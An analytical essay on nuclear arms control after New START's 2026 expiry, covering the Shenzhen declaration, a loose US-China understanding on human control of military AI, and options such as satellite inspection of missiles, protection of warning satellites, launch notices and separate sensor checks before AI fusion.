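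In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next month. The resolution urged nuclear states to keep command systems that use AI under human control. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already made much the same commitment, so a vote against the resolution does not show that a government wants automatic launch.

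On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, US European Command announced that the United States and Russia would resume high-level military dialogue, which had been suspended since late 2021. The two sides had agreed to this in Abu Dhabi during talks on the war in Ukraine. The dialogue gives officers someone to ask about an unexplained alarm, and each side can test it by calling, but it does not restore the information they would need to judge the answer.

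### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, the last on nuclear weapons. In it they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date and did not mention AI, satellites or missile defence. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin accepted at a news conference afterwards that the goals were not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply.

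Repeating the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" is not evidence of new restraint. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed it in 1985, and the Arms Control Association notes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT reaffirmed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Trump said the next day that China had agreed to three-way discussions of nuclear risks for the first time, according to TASS's *China agreed for first time for joint nuclear risks consultations*. Only the format is new, since all three countries already discuss the subject in the five-power process. Trump also predicted that China would catch up with the United States within ten years. To grow from about 620 warheads to the present American stockpile of about 3,700 in that time, China would have to add more than 300 a year. The Pentagon's forecast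 of more than 1,000 by 2030 would require only about 100 a year.

China showed small signs of movement. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi called for open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, and asked the three countries to communicate before acting on major sensitive issues. The Arms Control Association noted that his published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. The omission may signal a change in position, or the speech may just have been short. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, told Interfax on 20 November that, as he understood it, China's position had not changed. He saw no grounds for expecting formal bilateral or trilateral talks soon, though he thought the declaration could become a starting point.

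### An AI understanding without a shared text

Before the summit, negotiators reportedly focused on limiting AI in nuclear command because the war in Ukraine and North Korea's weapons had largely dropped off the agenda. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) attributes this to the South China Morning Post, which cited unnamed sources. The declaration included no limits on AI in nuclear command.

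A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, quotes two versions of it from that interview. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover even a program that picks out trucks in a photograph, while the second would exclude that program and nearly everything else that happens before an operation begins.

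The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a report by the news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese account of the leaders' September meeting had used almost the same words about AI in general, so Beijing may not think it agreed to anything new in November. The three governments published near-identical versions of the declaration, differing mainly in the order of names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*), but there is no public joint text of the AI understanding. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

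### Why human control is hard to verify

Satellites can photograph a new silo, but they cannot show whether software waits for a person's approval. To check that, inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret code a state owns, and the state could change it after they left. A demonstration would not prove that a system always requires human approval, because the same system might require it in peacetime and switch to automatic operation in a war, much as American officials intend for Golden Dome's interceptors.

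Governments could offer indirect evidence by publishing their procedures or explaining how they test their software. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's commercial origins help because its standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing secret military programmes. Such evidence would show that a government had thought about its promise, but not that it was keeping it.

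A promise not to automate nuclear launch still has some value against a government that automates its launch system to intimidate an opponent, because it would have to let the opponent know and so break the promise publicly. The promise offers much less protection against a government that automates in secret because it fears losing its leaders in a first strike.

Perry World House also observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. In its view, the risks of military AI come mainly from how organisations use the technology. Even if a president personally authorised every launch, as all these pledges require, they could still have only four minutes to judge a false alarm that one faulty program had put on every screen.

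### What the other measures would do

Several other proposals would do more to keep one failure from causing another.

| Measure | What it would separate | Can others verify it? | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal limit on launchers | Growth in forces from pressure to launch on warning | Largely, by satellite | Russia keeps a conditional version; China might accept a high ceiling |
| Satellite inspection of opened missiles | The loss of inspectors from errors in warhead estimates | Yes, except for decoys | No government has adopted it |
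| Pledge not to interfere with satellites | A silent satellite from suspicion of an attack | Partly, since blame can be uncertain | No public offer since February |
| Keep-out distance around warning satellites | A satellite fault from suspicion of an attack at close range | Yes, by telescope and radar | All three would lose some freedom to approach |
| Shared launch data | Tests and research rockets from false alarms | Yes, for launch notices | Works between the United States and Russia; China does it selectively |
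| Sensor readings that bypass AI fusion | A software error from apparent agreement between sensors | Not needed | Any government can do it alone |
| More time to decide | A false alarm from pressure to launch | Partly | Depends on confidence in surviving forces |

### Limits without a treaty

The simplest limit is a public promise not to exceed a ceiling. One proposal, in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, is for the United States, Russia and China each to deploy no more than 700 missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. The paper cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China is unlikely to pass 700 even if it loads every launcher it has. The ceiling would therefore be unlikely to constrain China soon, and China would not have to accept a lower one than the United States.

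Other countries could largely verify a ceiling on Chinese launchers without China's help. In 2021, several teams of outside analysts found hundreds of new Chinese silos in satellite photographs within two months. But such a ceiling would not limit the warheads the launchers carry, and the European Council on Foreign Relations accepts that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

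One answer is a counting rule that assigns a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, whatever it carries. If the rule assumed full loads, no country could evade the limit by secretly adding warheads. But Russia's land-based missiles and Bulavas alone would then count as 1,764 warheads, so either the old cap of 1,550 would have to rise or Russia would have to retire some missiles.

### Inspection by satellite

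Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose a way to check actual warhead loads without foreign inspectors on base. Under their plan for "cooperative technical means", each side would not interfere with the other's satellites, as under New START, and would also make its weapons easier for those satellites to observe.

The inspecting country would choose a missile and a time when its satellite passed overhead. The host would open the silo door or submarine hatch to show whether there was a missile inside. The crew would then uncover the missile's front end to show how many warheads it carried, leaving the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads on their way down, in view until the satellite had gone. Bombers and mobile launchers would have painted codes that a satellite could read. Each side would also announce each missile loading in advance. A study in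 2000 estimated that loading an SS-18 took about 12 hours, so satellites that returned more often than that would have a good chance of catching an unannounced loading.

The method needs very sharp pictures. Morić and Korda could not tell whether they were looking at missile canisters or water seals in a commercial image of open submarine hatches that showed details down to about 30 centimetres. American spy satellites can capture details of ten centimetres or less. Outsiders learned this in 2019, when Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian launch. The inspecting state would also need a clear sky, although radar satellites can track the vehicles around a silo through cloud.

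No satellite could tell a real warhead from a decoy, so each count would give only an upper limit. That limit is the important number for a worried planner, because an SS-18 carrying five cones cannot deliver ten warheads. Satellite checks would also disturb a base less than visits do, so the parties could allow more of them. If a country had overloaded one missile in ten, thirty random checks would find at least one overloaded missile about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰), compared with 65 per cent for ten checks.

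Yet the plan would make warhead counts depend on satellites. Inspectors on the ground could count warheads whatever was happening in orbit, but a laser that blinded a satellite would now also stop the counts. Morić and Korda also want AI to count bombers in radar images, with sharper pictures of the painted codes as a check, and that check would depend on satellites too. Their proposal includes non-interference, which they call especially important. Without it, the plan would keep the loss of inspections from producing bad estimates but leave those estimates more exposed to an attack in space.

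Russia has objected to inspections mainly because they are intrusive. When Putin suspended New START in 2023, he complained that the Americans wanted Russia's strategic defeat and were still trying to get to its nuclear facilities. Satellite checks would partly meet that complaint. China would be harder to persuade, because secrecy helps protect a small force, but opening its silo doors for satellites would resolve the largest open question about its arsenal. Morić and Korda would let states remove or hide the markings on launchers that are on patrol, which would protect the missiles that most need concealment.

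### Protecting the satellites

A stand-alone pledge could restore the ban on interference without waiting for new limits on missiles. It could also explicitly mention early-warning satellites, which New START never did. In the earlier crisis example, a ban prevented about a third of the cases in which a satellite went silent, though each remaining case was somewhat more likely to mean a nuclear attack.

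Agreeing on which satellites the pledge covers would be difficult. *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (ECNS, 2025) reports a joint statement in which the two governments condemned the use of commercial space systems to intervene in other countries' wars. Russia is therefore unlikely to extend the pledge to a company such as ICEYE while its radar images help Ukraine. Golden Dome causes a similar problem with government satellites. If one American satellite both warns of a nuclear attack and guides interceptors, a Russian promise to leave it alone would also protect the missile defense system. A narrow pledge covering warning satellites in high orbits has the best chance, provided the United States keeps them separate from the interceptors.

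A keep-out distance would be easier to check than a promise not to jam. Suppose no foreign spacecraft were allowed within 700 kilometres of a warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit. One degree of that orbit is about 735 kilometres long, so a spacecraft drifting at a degree a day would take almost a day to reach the satellite from the edge of the zone. With roughly ten times as much fuel, it could get there in a little over two hours. Telescopes could detect either approach, and if a satellite failed with nothing inside the zone, officers could quickly rule out an attack at close range.

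The rule would not stop lasers, radio jammers, cyberattacks or missiles from the ground. It would also limit American inspection satellites, which have flown close to Chinese ones. That would remove one way to find out why a satellite has failed. Governments would have to say which satellites the rule covered. This would reveal little about the main American warning satellites, whose positions are predictable, but more about sensors mounted on secret spacecraft.

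### Sharing launch data

In June 2000 Putin and President Bill Clinton agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where Russian and American officers would work together and exchange data from their warning systems. Over the previous New Year, when people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian officers had joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado to watch for launches. The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments argued over taxes and legal liability, and then relations worsened.

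Such a centre would help most with accidents, tests and launches by other countries. It would help much less in the case people fear most, when an American sensor reports a Russian attack. The American president would learn almost nothing from Russian data showing no launch, because Russia would send the same data if it had attacked. In the earlier crisis example, the chance that the alarm was real would stay at about 50 per cent. Each side could still learn from years of ordinary exchanges how the other's sensors behave and which of its own were faulty.

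Advance notice of launches is a smaller step and has worked for decades. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests extending it to all three countries. It says China voluntarily gave notice of its 2026 test in the Pacific, as it had in 2024, though the Americans reportedly got little warning. The Council also proposes that China open a risk reduction centre like those in Washington and Moscow, which operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the American centre used its link to Moscow to assure the Kremlin that the higher US alert was not aimed at Russia, and a Chinese centre could have passed the same message to Beijing.

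### What a government can do alone

Of these dangers, a country can most easily reduce without foreign help the danger that one program puts the same error on several screens. Its warning centre can keep a separate line from each sensor to an officer who sees the readings before any AI system combines them. In the earlier peacetime example, a double alarm was only about 9 per cent likely to be real when a fusion program caused a tenth of each sensor's false alarms. If officers who compared the separate readings caught nine in ten of the program's errors and dismissed no real attacks, that figure would rise to about 48 per cent, or to about 84 per cent if they caught 99 in 100.

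Having officers look at sensor readings separately takes staff and perhaps a minute or two, and it works only if they keep practising. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that the United States develop criteria for exactly how and when to keep humans in the loop on all nuclear-related processes. Requiring these separate checks would be a good place to start. The United States and Russia would not have to trust each other for the checks to work, and Russia would be safer if American officers did them.

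Giving leaders more time to decide is harder. A president could keep the ability to launch on warning but stop planning to depend on it, or put more weapons at sea and protect the communications links to them. A country that gives up launch on warning loses some protection against a deliberate attack unless enough of its missiles would survive that attack, so waiting suits the United States better than China or Russia.

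Governments could also make missiles slower to launch, for instance by storing the warheads separately, as China does with most of its own. Satellites could detect some of the work needed to put the warheads back. But in a crisis both sides might rush to do that, because whichever finished first would have an advantage. Slower missiles are therefore safest for a country that also has submarines on patrol, because it could still retaliate if the other side finished first.

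### Separate agreements or one package

Ryabkov told Interfax that nuclear risks could not be treated separately from the other factors that affect strategic stability, and called this an irrevocable part of Russia's position. He thought it rash to reduce security to the nuclear factor while new military technologies kept appearing. China and Russia made a similar argument in the joint statement reported by ECNS. They called the link between offensive and defensive weapons the core principle of strategic stability and said Golden Dome negates it. They also objected to interceptors in orbit and to "left-of-launch" attacks, which target missiles before they take off.

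The bargaining reflects a real strategic problem. A missile shield matters most against the few missiles that survive a first strike, so China would be unwise to accept a fixed limit on its missiles while the shield could grow without limit. A package also allows trades. For example, the United States might restrain its interceptors in return for Russian limits on shorter-range weapons.

Washington wants China included in any replacement for New START. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese ask in return whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, nearly three times the Chinese stockpile. China proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first. Critics call this unenforceable, and a government could break it, like a promise of human control, without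 any visible preparation.

Governments rarely agree, which favours negotiating measures separately. Suppose each of five measures has an independent 60 per cent chance of acceptance. A package that needs all five would succeed about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵), while separate negotiations would produce three agreements on average. Trades within the package could improve its odds, but they would have to improve them a great deal to match separate agreements. Perry World House doubts that governments can adapt the Cold War model to three large nuclear powers. It sees more promise in a separate track on AI and nuclear weapons, which could use the momentum behind AI safety and draw on China's standing as a leader in AI.

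Recent experience also supports keeping some agreements separate. The ban on interfering with satellites lapsed with New START because it was part of that treaty, while the 1988 agreement on launch notices was separate and survived.

Ryabkov's argument is strongest for limits on missiles, whose value depends on the other side's defences. It is weak for launch notices, because a Chinese notice to Washington would prevent the same misunderstanding whether or not anyone builds Golden Dome. It is weaker still for separate sensor readings, which need no agreement. Satellite inspection is an intermediate case, because it could start before a settlement on missile defence but would need an accompanying ban on interfering with the satellites used for it.

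Russian officials have also wanted Britain and France in any multilateral talks in the past. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks their participation might help to bring China in, and would change little for them because they already announce their launches voluntarily. Britain and France have preferred to keep such talks inside the five-power process. Europeans also fear that Washington would make concessions over Ukraine to get an arms control deal with Moscow.
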